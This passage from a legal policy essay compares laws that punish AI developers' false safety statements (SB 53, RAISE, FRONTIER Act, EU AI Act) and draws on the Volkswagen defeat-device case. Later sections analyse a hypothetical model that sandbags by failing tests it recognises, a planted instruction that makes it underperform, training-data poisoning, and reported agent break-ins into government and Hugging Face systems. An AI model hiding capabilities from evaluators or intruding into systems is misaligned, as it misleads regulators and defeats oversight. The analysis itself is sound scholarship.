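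A duty to tell answers much of the objection because it penalizes silence. If the law requires the account of the twelve tests and fines a developer $1 million for withholding it, and regulators catch half of those who do, silence costs $500,000 on average. The honest developer will then publish, even though it still faces the $220,000 risk. A legislator can reduce that risk by protecting clearly labeled predictions and early incident notices that turn out to be wrong, as long as the developer believed them and corrects them promptly. Without that protection, a company in OpenAI's position would have a good legal reason to spend weeks checking its facts before writing to anyone.

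The objection remains strong for information that no rule requires developers to disclose. Developers publish research on their models' failures that a regulator would not have known to ask for, and heavy liability for honest mistakes could discourage it. Lighter penalties for voluntary publications would help, but a developer should not escape punishment for a deliberate lie by calling it research.

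A duty to tell can also discourage companies from looking for problems they would have to report, much as a ban on knowing lies can discourage them from testing. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching what it described as billions of old runs, and it later said this kind of review was costing more than $500,000 a day. A company with no duty to search can avoid both the expense and the embarrassment by stopping the review. A reporting duty for AI agents therefore needs a companion rule requiring developers to keep their agents' logs and check them for break-ins.

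## What AI statutes and bills say about developers' false statements

Suppose the developer, instead of filing its report with a regulator, publishes the sentence "testing found no such capability" on its website the day it releases the model. Section 1001 is a poor fit, because the company is addressing the public and there may be no federal agency dealing with the matter. Several recent AI laws cover such statements directly by requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and forbidding them to mislead people about it.

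California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act fines companies that mislead the authorities. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal ban on false statements by developers. The American measures apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

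| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Companies answering an authority | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Which statements | Any about catastrophic risk; for large developers, also any about following their own safety framework | Much the same | Only the public transparency report | Replies to official requests | Replies to the European Commission's requests |
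| Wording | Materially false or misleading | Materially false or misleading | Inaccurate, or conveying a false impression | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| State of mind | None stated | None stated | Knowing | Affects the size of the fine | Intent or negligence |
| Defense | Good faith and reasonable | Good faith and reasonable | Good faith and reasonable | None specified | None specified |
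| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | National authorities | European Commission |

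All five provisions rely on fines. The American ones fine the company and leave alone the employee who wrote the sentence.

### The state laws

California's ban covers a developer's false statements anywhere, including in a published report, a letter to an official or a podcast, but only if they concern catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer's statement about a hazardous task is therefore covered if the task is making a dangerous pathogen,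 but probably not if it is picking locks.

This breadth could cause trouble in court because *Alvarez* gives some protection to lies told to the public. California could reply that misleading advertising has little constitutional protection, but that argument is stronger for a product page than for a chief executive's essay on the future of technology.

The law's penalties also cover only large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a model above the law's threshold for models and lied about its dangers would break the law but would not face a fine under it.

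Legislators softened the ban late in the bill's passage. To answer opponents, they exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Because of the last two changes, a developer that lies risks a smaller fine and is less likely to be caught. Whistleblower protection partly makes up for the missing audits, since an employee responsible for assessing these risks can report a false statement to the attorney general without losing her job for it. Contractors lost that protection in the same round of changes.

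The California law also leaves developers free to test very little. According to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A large developer could still stop testing when it chose, unless its own safety framework promised more tests.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, banned "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March 2026 amendments replaced most of that text with language close to California's and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the developer acted knowingly. The higher maximum for repeat violations is useful against a developer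 that would accept the first fine as a business expense.

Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit requirement that California removed. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards, beginning in 2028. An auditor who asks for the full list of tests could expose the sentence about the twelve tests without a whistleblower. The audits' effect on honesty depends on what the auditor may see and whether the developer can lie to the auditor without penalty.

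Anthropic supported the California bill, and the same article quotes a reporter, Rebecca Kern, as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. The companies' involvement may explain why the rules require information that large developers mostly publish already. A ban on lying can still be useful, because a company that supports the ban may be tempted to break it when a test goes badly.

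### The federal ban on false impressions

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Section 4 of the bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Section 4(e) would forbid the developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject the report must cover.

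The phrase "false impression" makes this wording the broadest of the five. A developer that wrote "eleven of twelve runs found no such capability" could not defend itself under *Thompson* by arguing that its words were true.

Section 4(e) also has no materiality requirement. The report must list the languages that the model supports, so a developer that knowingly listed Welsh for a model that barely works in Welsh could owe as large a penalty as one that hid a dangerous capability. A prosecutor would be unlikely to bring that case, but adding the word "material" would still improve the bill.

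But Section 4(e)'s ban covers only the transparency report. If the developer published a careful report and then told a newspaper that "testing found no such capability", the ban would not apply, though California's law would.

The state-of-mind rule is puzzling because the bill bans only knowing inaccuracies but also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Probably few people knowingly write something false in good faith, though the exemption would protect a developer who rounded a number or simplified a result for general readers. The government could argue that "knowingly" applies only to making the statement and not to its inaccuracy, since otherwise the exemption would have almost no effect. That argument would probably fail, because courts usually read "knowingly" as covering the fact that makes the conduct wrong. Congress could settle the matter by deleting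 either "knowingly" or the exemption.

In the running case, the government might not need Section 4(e). The report must include information about each catastrophic-risk assessment the developer conducted under its safety framework, and about "the results of each such assessment". A report that omits the twelfth test may be incomplete, which also violates Section 4 and carries the same maximum fine. The bill states no mental element for that violation. The developer would answer that the twelve tests were a single assessment and that it had reported the overall result. Regulations that defined each individual test as an assessment would rule out that answer.

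The bill does little about errors discovered after publication. If a tester finds the twelfth log a month later, Section 4 does not expressly require the developer to correct its report. The government could argue that a developer that knowingly leaves a false sentence on its website is still making the statement, especially since each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The developer would reply that it made the statement once, in good faith. The bill would be much clearer if it required corrections within a fixed number of days.

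Under a separate registration rule, large frontier developers would have to file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts with the Commerce Department. False information in it would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day, even if the company didn't know it was false. This strictness is reasonable because a company can easily check who owns it.

### Lying to a licensed verifier

Section 5 of the bill would require each "very large" frontier developer to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer is very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. The verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

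The developer would have to give the verifier timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If it materially restricted access, the verifier would have to describe the restriction in its report. A developer that denied access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

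After each assessment, the developer has fourteen days from receiving the verifier's report to tell the verifier how it will carry out the recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within thirty days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Commerce Department a "post-assessment report" that summarizes the verifier's key findings and opinion.

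A developer that makes "a material misrepresentation or omission" in this post-assessment report faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The clause does require materiality, but it does not mention knowledge and has no exemption for good faith, so it is stricter than the ban on false statements in the public report. The difference makes some sense, because officials may rely partly on the post-assessment report when deciding whether to restrict a model.

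The bill does not expressly ban lying to the verifier. Suppose the verifier asks how many tests the developer ran, and the head of testing falsely says eleven. The verifier examines those eleven, finds nothing alarming and reports that the safeguards are adequate. The developer then sends the department a summary that accurately reports the verifier's findings, although those findings are based on a lie.

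The government could still argue that a false answer breaches the duty of access by denying the verifier information it reasonably needs. It could also argue that the post-assessment report omitted a material fact by not disclosing that the developer had misled the verifier. Outside the Eleventh Circuit, Section 1001 would probably apply too, since federal law would require the assessment. But Congress could settle the question by forbidding developers to mislead a verifier, copying the rule that protects financial auditors.

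The bill is stricter about the verifier's honesty. The verifier may not knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion, and its lead partner must sign a certificate that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material. The developer's officers do not have to sign anything comparable. In the example, the partner who believed the false answer would have to sign the certificate, and the person who gave that answer would not be named.

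A dishonest verifier would risk losing its license, but the bill sets no fine for its misrepresentations. The verifier would also be immune from most lawsuits over the catastrophes its assessments are supposed to help prevent. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. Because the verifier sends its reports to a federal department, its staff could still go to prison under Section 1001 for knowingly lying in them.

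If a verifier concluded that something in an earlier post-assessment report was no longer accurate or was materially misleading, it would have seven days to tell the department. In the case of the late-discovered log, the duty to report would therefore fall on the verifier, which may never hear of the log, rather than on the developer that has it. The department could also order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which could expose a developer's lie.

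The FRONTIER Act also has a smaller gap on records. Section 5 would require developers to keep the materials supporting each assessment for five years, but the list of violations that lead to a fine does not include that duty. A developer that destroyed the twelfth log would face more legal risk under Section 1519 than under the FRONTIER Act.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

These laws also make developers report accidents by a deadline. California gives a frontier developer fifteen days after it discovers a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives it 72 hours. The federal FRONTIER Act would also allow 72 hours, starting when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California shortens the period to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as would the FRONTIER Act.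 Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models in the EU must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. California's law counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition the federal bill lacks. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so even if California's law had covered it, OpenAI would not have had to report it as a loss of control. Under the federal wording, a regulator could have argued that an agent that hacked into a government website was out of control, and that the 72 hours began no later than August 12, when OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have disputed that the agent was out of control.

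Neither definition covers a bad test result, though both include some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The twelfth test would therefore not trigger a reporting deadline. Regulators would learn of it, if at all, from the transparency report or from the periodic summaries that large developers must send them about risks from internal use.

### Whether the fines are large enough

The EU AI Act sets fines for misleading regulators in two ways. Under Article 99, a company that misleads a national authority risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, less than the 3% for breaking most of the act's duties or the 7% for using a prohibited form of AI. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, sets the same 3% maximum for breaking the rules, giving misleading replies, and refusing to let the European Commission evaluate a model. A developer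 that gave the Commission a weakened copy of its model would arguably fall under the provision on refusals too.

The deterrence condition shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an honest developer has a 60% chance of having to pay a penalty for its breach, and a liar who is caught pays the maximum penalty for the breach plus the maximum for the lie.

| Law | Maximum for the breach | Maximum for the lie | Lie pays if it cuts the 60% chance of discovery below |
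|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 99, prohibited uses | 7% of turnover | 1% | 52.5% |
| EU Article 99, most other duties | 3% | 1% | 45% |
| EU Article 101 | 3% | 3% | 30% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 30% |

A law that sets the same fine for a lie as for the breach it conceals deters lies that reduce the chance of discovery by up to half. Such a law would deter considerably more lies than Article 99 does, but a developer that holds the only copy of the log can probably reduce that chance by more than half. The figures also overstate how well the EU's rules deter lying, because they assume that the two fines are added together and that the Commission imposes the maximum for each.

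California's $1 million maximum fine looks like a weaker deterrent when the developer has more at stake than the fine. Suppose an honest report would require the developer, under its own safety framework, to delay the model at a cost of $50 million. The extra $1 million would deter the lie only if the chance of discovery were above about 59%. With the original $10 million maximum, the threshold would have been 50%. Neither amount would deter a developer that was confident it could conceal the twelfth test.

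The daily fine in the FRONTIER Act could be much larger. A false report that stayed online for 100 days could cost the developer $100 million, enough in this example to deter a lie that cuts the chance of discovery to 20%. But that total depends on whether a court accepts that a false statement "continues" while it remains on a website. If Congress wants the fine to deter such lies, it should write that definition into the statute.

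The bill's harshest penalties are for disobeying an order from the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating that order could cost $10 million per day. Willful violations are crimes punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to the bill's summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The bill itself sets no prison term for lying, although a lie could keep the secretary from issuing an order in the first place.

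### What general law adds

Section 1001 would supply much of the threat behind these rules. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the registration statement, the incident reports and the post-assessment report would all go to the Commerce Department, and an employee who knowingly and willfully lied in one of them could face five years in prison. That partly explains how the bill can work without criminal penalties of its own for lies. The risk of prison also gives the employee who writes a report a reason to be careful, which a fine on her employer may not.

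Section 1001 adds less to state law. It would usually not cover a false incident report sent only to California's Office of Emergency Services, because no federal agency is involved.

The most useful general law for claims made to the public is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

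The FTC has used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general writing. The case resembles the developer's because Workado's claims were about what its own AI could do. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without evidence.

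A claim that a model is safe from misuse fits consumer law less well. A business that buys a chatbot to answer customers may not care whether a stranger could use the model to make a pathogen. The FTC normally presumes that a company's express claims are material, but the developer could try to rebut that presumption by showing that no customer chose the product because of the claim.

The FTC has also used this power for decades against companies that broke their published privacy policies, on the theory that a broken promise misleads the people who relied on it. A developer that publicly pledged to let outsiders test every model before release, and then skipped the testing, could face a similar charge. A pledge to "aim" for such testing would be much harder to enforce.

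The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay for a first deception. The Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management* (2021) closed the agency's usual route to court for recovering consumers' losses, and a first case often ends with an order to stop. Fines of more than $50,000 per violation generally become available only when the company breaks that order. A developer could therefore profit from a lie about a model and pay little under this law.

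| Where the developer says "testing found no such capability" | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | California SB 53 | General federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on its website | Banned if knowing | Banned | FTC Act |
| Post-assessment report to the Commerce Department | Banned, with no knowledge requirement | Banned | Section 1001 |
| Answer to a licensed verifier | No express ban | Banned | Perhaps Section 1001 |
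| Newspaper interview | Not banned | Probably banned | FTC Act, if it promotes the product |

### What would happen to the state bans

The FRONTIER Act might preempt the laws in the third column of that table. As introduced, it would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. That would probably include California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and its equivalents in other states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws that would be "federalized". State consumer-protection laws that apply to every industry would remain in force.

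Replacing the three state laws with one federal law would make fewer kinds of false statement illegal under AI-specific law. For example, a developer that misled a newspaper or a verifier would no longer face an AI-specific ban on doing so.

Critics have made the broader version of this complaint. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the larger draft that preceded the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its treatment of state laws made it harmful on balance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have protected whistleblowers, while the FRONTIER Act has no section on them. Industry groups reply that companies need one set of rules. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued at a December debate that conflicting state requirements weigh most heavily on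 small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weak for false-statement rules, because a company that tells the truth in every state complies with all of them, and few small businesses can afford to train a model above the threshold.

On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's ban would presumably qualify, since it covers more statements and does not require knowledge. The revision would also expand independent verification, but Trahan had not released its full text by the end of November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's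 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks but warns that divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

### Other proposals and the enforcement record

A follow-up proposal in New York, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would add certification by a company officer. None of the American provisions compared above requires a named person at the developer to vouch for its claims. The value of certification would depend on whether officers also had to vouch, as they do under Sarbanes-Oxley, for the system that brings them test results.

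Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026. Under that bill, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and report incidents, and whistleblowers on their staff would have protection. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act goes much further. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release. Officials would still need the developer to tell them which version of the model they had received and what earlier tests had found.

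The laws have hardly been tested, and California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under the false-statement ban. The best-known complaint came in February 2026 from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's published framework seemed to call for certain safeguards against misbehavior by models with high cybersecurity capability, and the group said that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said that it had complied, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

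That dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI followed its own rules, but it shows how a false-statement case might begin. The state can punish a developer for claiming to have followed its framework if the claim is materially false. If the framework is ambiguous, the developer can say it read the words differently, and the good-faith exemption will often protect it. Developers therefore have some reason to write vague frameworks. Regulators could limit this by requiring measurable thresholds, such as a stated test score at which a safeguard becomes mandatory.

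### Reaching companies through a treaty

Governments might one day agree to ban some kinds of AI development, or to declare their largest training projects to one another. A treaty normally binds states, so a company that lied to inspectors would not itself have broken it. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses this problem by requiring each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. Each state must also extend those laws to its citizens when they act abroad.

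National laws then supply the details, including rules about lying. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offense to knowingly give a false or misleading answer to an official demand for information. American chemical companies send their declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Commerce Department, so a knowing and willful lie in one already violates Section 1001.

An AI treaty could use the same method. Suppose it banned training models that can help make a pathogen and required each government to collect test results from developers. The developer would send its statement about the twelve tests to a national authority, which would pass it to an international body. If the statement was a lie, national prosecutors would charge the people responsible with an offense that the treaty had required the country to create.

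However, copying Article VII word for word would leave gaps. It requires criminal laws against the prohibited activity but doesn't expressly mention false declarations. An AI treaty should name them, along with lies told directly to international inspectors, which a national false-statement law may not prohibit. Article VII's duty to punish conduct abroad also applies only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. If a developer's foreign subsidiary ran the twelfth test and filed the false report, the developer's home country might be unable to prosecute the developer, although it could still prosecute any of its citizens who took part.

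National courts may also read the offenses differently. In *Bond* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the American chemical weapons offense to a woman who had spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. It doubted that Congress had meant a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault. With AI declarations, one country might punish half-truths and another only outright falsehoods, and developers could choose where to file. A treaty could reduce these differences by defining the offense, for example as a knowingly false or misleading statement on a material point.

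The method works only if governments want to enforce it. A state that secretly backs a banned project has no reason to prosecute the company that lies on its behalf. The other members would need their own evidence against such a state, from inspections, satellite images of data centers or employees willing to talk.

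## When the AI system misleads the evaluator

In the version of the case where everyone at the developer is honest, the model gives useless answers in all twelve tests because it picks up signs that it is being tested. The company reports that "testing found no such capability". Engineers discover only after release that the model helps ordinary users and that it reacts to cues such as the tidy wording of a test question. Nobody at the company trained it to react to these cues.

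The report truthfully states that testing found nothing. Preserved logs would expose a developer who lied about the results, but here they accurately record the model's twelve failures. The regulator has still released a model based on a false belief about what it can do, just as if an employee had concealed a result.

Words like "hid" and "misled" describe only the model's behavior here. Its answers left the evaluators with a false belief, but these words don't imply that it intended to.

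### Whether anyone has committed an offense

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The L.A. Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes the episode as "a string of white-collar felonies if it were human". Nobody could charge the software, because it is not human. The same problem arises when an AI system gives a false answer in a test.

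Suppose evaluators from a federal agency ask the model whether it can help with the task, and it replies that it does not know how. The table compares that reply with the elements of Section 1001.

| Element | Does the model's reply satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| A false statement | Yes, if the model can in fact help |
| Materiality | Yes, because the answer could affect the decision on release |
| A federal matter | Yes, because a federal agency is testing the model |
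| A person who makes the statement | No, because a model is neither a human being nor a company |
| Knowledge and willfulness | Disputed for the model, absent for the developer |

A prosecutor could argue that the model "knew" the truth because it gave users the correct instructions a week later. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that text might contain a plan to fail the test. But the test wording might have made the model perform worse, as an oddly phrased exam question can cause a student who knows the subject to answer incorrectly. In that case, the model's wrong reply would not resemble a lie.

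Courts usually decide what a human defendant knew partly by asking what an ordinary person would have known. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains why that method works badly for software. People share much common sense and experience, whereas AI systems come in many designs, and none is guaranteed to have any particular piece of knowledge. To tell an intentional falsehood from a reckless one, a court would need experts to explain what the system's internal model of the world contained and how it differed from reality.

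Even with perfect evidence of the model's knowledge, no one could be charged under Section 1001. The model is not a legal person, and the developer, which is one, did not knowingly lie. Perjury does not fit either, since a model cannot take an oath that exposes it to punishment.

### Using a model to tell the lie

The result changes if someone at the company uses the model as a tool. Suppose the head of testing learns that a hidden instruction makes the model perform badly on hazardous tasks. She adds it to the copy that goes to the government evaluators, and the model tells them it does not know how to help.

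The head of testing may be guilty here under the same rule that makes her guilty when an unsuspecting executive signs her false report. Section 2(b) of Title 18 covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done", and it does not require the intermediary to be guilty. The defense would argue that the intermediary must at least be human, because software does not perform "acts". That argument seems weak, since liability under the section depends on whether the act would be a crime if the defendant had performed it personally, and the head of testing would plainly have committed a crime by giving the evaluators the same answer herself.

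In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) accept that a less capable AI system used as an instrument of crime may count as an "innocent agent", like a child whom an adult sends to steal. They build on a 2010 article by Gabriel Hallevy, who called the human in such cases a perpetrator via another. The analogy is weaker for a system that chooses its own methods. If the head of testing tells an AI agent only to "get the model approved", and the agent decides by itself to lie to the evaluators, prosecutors would have trouble proving that she willfully caused the lie.

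Prosecutors would also have trouble if the model never said anything false. A model that gives a poor answer to a chemistry question has arguably made no statement about its abilities. They could instead charge the head of testing with concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, but they would have to find a specific duty to disclose the hidden instruction.

Section 2(b) can also reach someone outside the company. If a saboteur corrupts the training data so that the model fails government tests, the saboteur may have caused the false answers, while the developer is another victim.

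### When a company answers for its chatbot

Civil law attributes a machine's statements to a company much more easily. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had booked flights after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot had told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his tickets. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

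Air Canada was liable for the false answer even if nobody at the company knew about it. A similar rule could treat a model's reply to an evaluator as the developer's own statement, and California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might then apply. A developer that had carefully checked whether the model recognized it was being tested could rely on the exemption for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

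Air Canada's case differs from an evaluation because the airline had put the chatbot on its website to speak to customers on its behalf. A developer gives a model to evaluators so that they can examine it, much as a carmaker submits a car for testing. Evaluators should not treat the model as a company spokesperson, and a rule that treated it as one might make developers less willing to let outsiders question it.

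Acting like an agent does not make software a legal agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) criticizes scholars for applying a "duck test", which counts anything that looks and behaves like an agent as one. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on agency law only by analogy. It suggests liability for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doubts that this liability should be limited to foreseeable harm, because these systems are so hard to predict. It also considers holding agents built for a specialized field to a higher standard than general-purpose ones. A model adapted for biology would then need more careful testing than an ordinary chatbot, but leading companies might leave the specialized work to poorer firms that do it less safely.

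### Objective standards or ascribed intent

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) makes the best-known proposal for avoiding arguments about machine minds. It starts from the worry that a law depending on intention might excuse harm done through AI altogether, because the software has no intention and its owner did not intend that particular harm.

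They argue that when a legal rule requires intent, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When a rule would require knowledge or recklessness from a human, they argue that courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. People and companies remain responsible under both approaches.

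In the running case, a court applying this proposal would ask whether a reasonable developer would have disguised some of its tests, looked for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, or told the regulator that it had done neither. The court would not ask whether the model meant to fool anyone. Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot that falsely accuses a real person of crimes to a defective product, not to a dishonest journalist. An evaluator could similarly think of a model with misleading test results as a product with a defective gauge.

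Ayres and Balkin justify the change by asking why the law requires a guilty mind at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required proof that the speaker was at least reckless about whether his words were threatening. Justice Kagan explained that without this requirement, the law might frighten people out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that current AI programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

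That is true of the model but not of the developer, which would face the penalty and might respond by saying less or refusing outside tests. As with recklessness, it is safer to use the standard only for civil fines and orders to retest a model, and to reserve prison for knowing lies. Ayres and Balkin also discuss a milder version, a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have made companies strictly liable for securities violations involving AI unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

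Gervais and Nay see more value in ascribing intent to AI systems. They argue that legal intent has never simply meant what is in someone's head. In contract law, a man who signs an agreement to sell his farm, privately meaning it as a joke, may still have to sell if his words seemed serious. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. On this view, a judge need only decide whether treating a model's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular rule, not whether the model "really" intended to deceive.

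Gervais and Nay also tested AI agents. In one experiment, agents kept pursuing a goal as obstacles repeatedly blocked their plans. In another, agents negotiating with each other used deceptive tactics, such as claiming constraints that did not exist. These results make it harder for a developer to say that strategic falsehood by an AI agent was unimaginable, though they don't show that a model would hide a dangerous capability from evaluators.

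*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that words like "want" can describe a goal-directed system without treating it as human or implying that it has feelings. Such a system behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about a particular state of affairs, and "want" can describe that pattern. Evaluators could use "deceive" in the same way. If a model gives correct answers when it detects ordinary use and wrong ones when it detects a test, and adjusts when the cues change, "deceptive" is a useful description of its behavior.

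The label is useful because it separates deception from ordinary error. A better test of the same kind may resolve the question when a model fails through lack of skill, but if the model's answers depend on recognizing the test, repeating it may only make the false result look more certain. Using the label does not require blaming the model. Gervais and Nay reject the idea of transferring a guilty mind to the machine, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.

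They would instead ask whether the developer consciously ignored a serious risk when it released the model. They add that a developer that declines to stress-test its system may be willfully blind. That stretches *Global-Tech* if the developer skipped the test only to save money. Recklessness fits better if staff had already seen the model behave differently in tests.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a more ambitious approach, in which AI agents would have legal duties of their own and courts might judge them by the standard of a "reasonable robot". It also raises the concern that an agent could obey existing law and still cause harm, because legislators wrote that law for human speed and abilities. A model that obeyed perjury law could still mislead evaluators with literally true answers like Bronston's.

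### Volkswagen's two modes

The closest precedent for a product that behaves differently under test is Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company wanted to sell them in the United States, which had strict limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. According to facts Volkswagen later admitted, its engineers could not design a car that would both meet those limits and sell, so from about 2006 they designed software to recognize the official emissions test.

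In that test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software checked whether signals such as speed and steering matched those of a laboratory test. When they did, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it ran them less, and some cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The laboratory logs were accurate in the Volkswagen case too, because the cars' emissions really were low during the laboratory tests. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagens greatly exceeded the emissions limits when driven on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. California and federal regulators questioned the company for more than a year, during which its employees blamed technical faults and offered a recall that did not fix the problem. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators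 made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

### How the car behaves and what the people said

US rules against "defeat devices" focus on the car's design. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a defeat device as a design element that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving. Exceptions apply, for instance, when the official test already covers those conditions or when the engine needs protection from damage. The definition does not require that anyone meant to cheat, or even that the software can recognize a test.

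In 1995 General Motors agreed to a settlement worth about $45 million over about 470,000 Cadillacs. The engines tended to stall when the climate control was on, so engineers programmed them to burn a richer fuel mixture, which raised carbon monoxide emissions. The official test was run with the climate control off. General Motors disputed the government's claim that this was a defeat device, but the case shows that the rule extends well beyond software written to fool an inspector.

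Two other rules support the ban. Manufacturers must list the devices that change how emission controls work and justify any that weaken those controls. The EPA may also test a car under any conditions drivers can reasonably be expected to meet, so a manufacturer cannot rely on designing for one known test. The EPA's approval does not cover a car that differs from the one described in the application, and selling such a car violates the Clean Air Act whether or not the seller knew about the difference.

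The act is less strict about separate parts. It bans making, selling or installing a part whose principal effect is to defeat emission controls if the person "knows or should know" of that use. "Should know" is an objective standard much like the one Ayres and Balkin propose.

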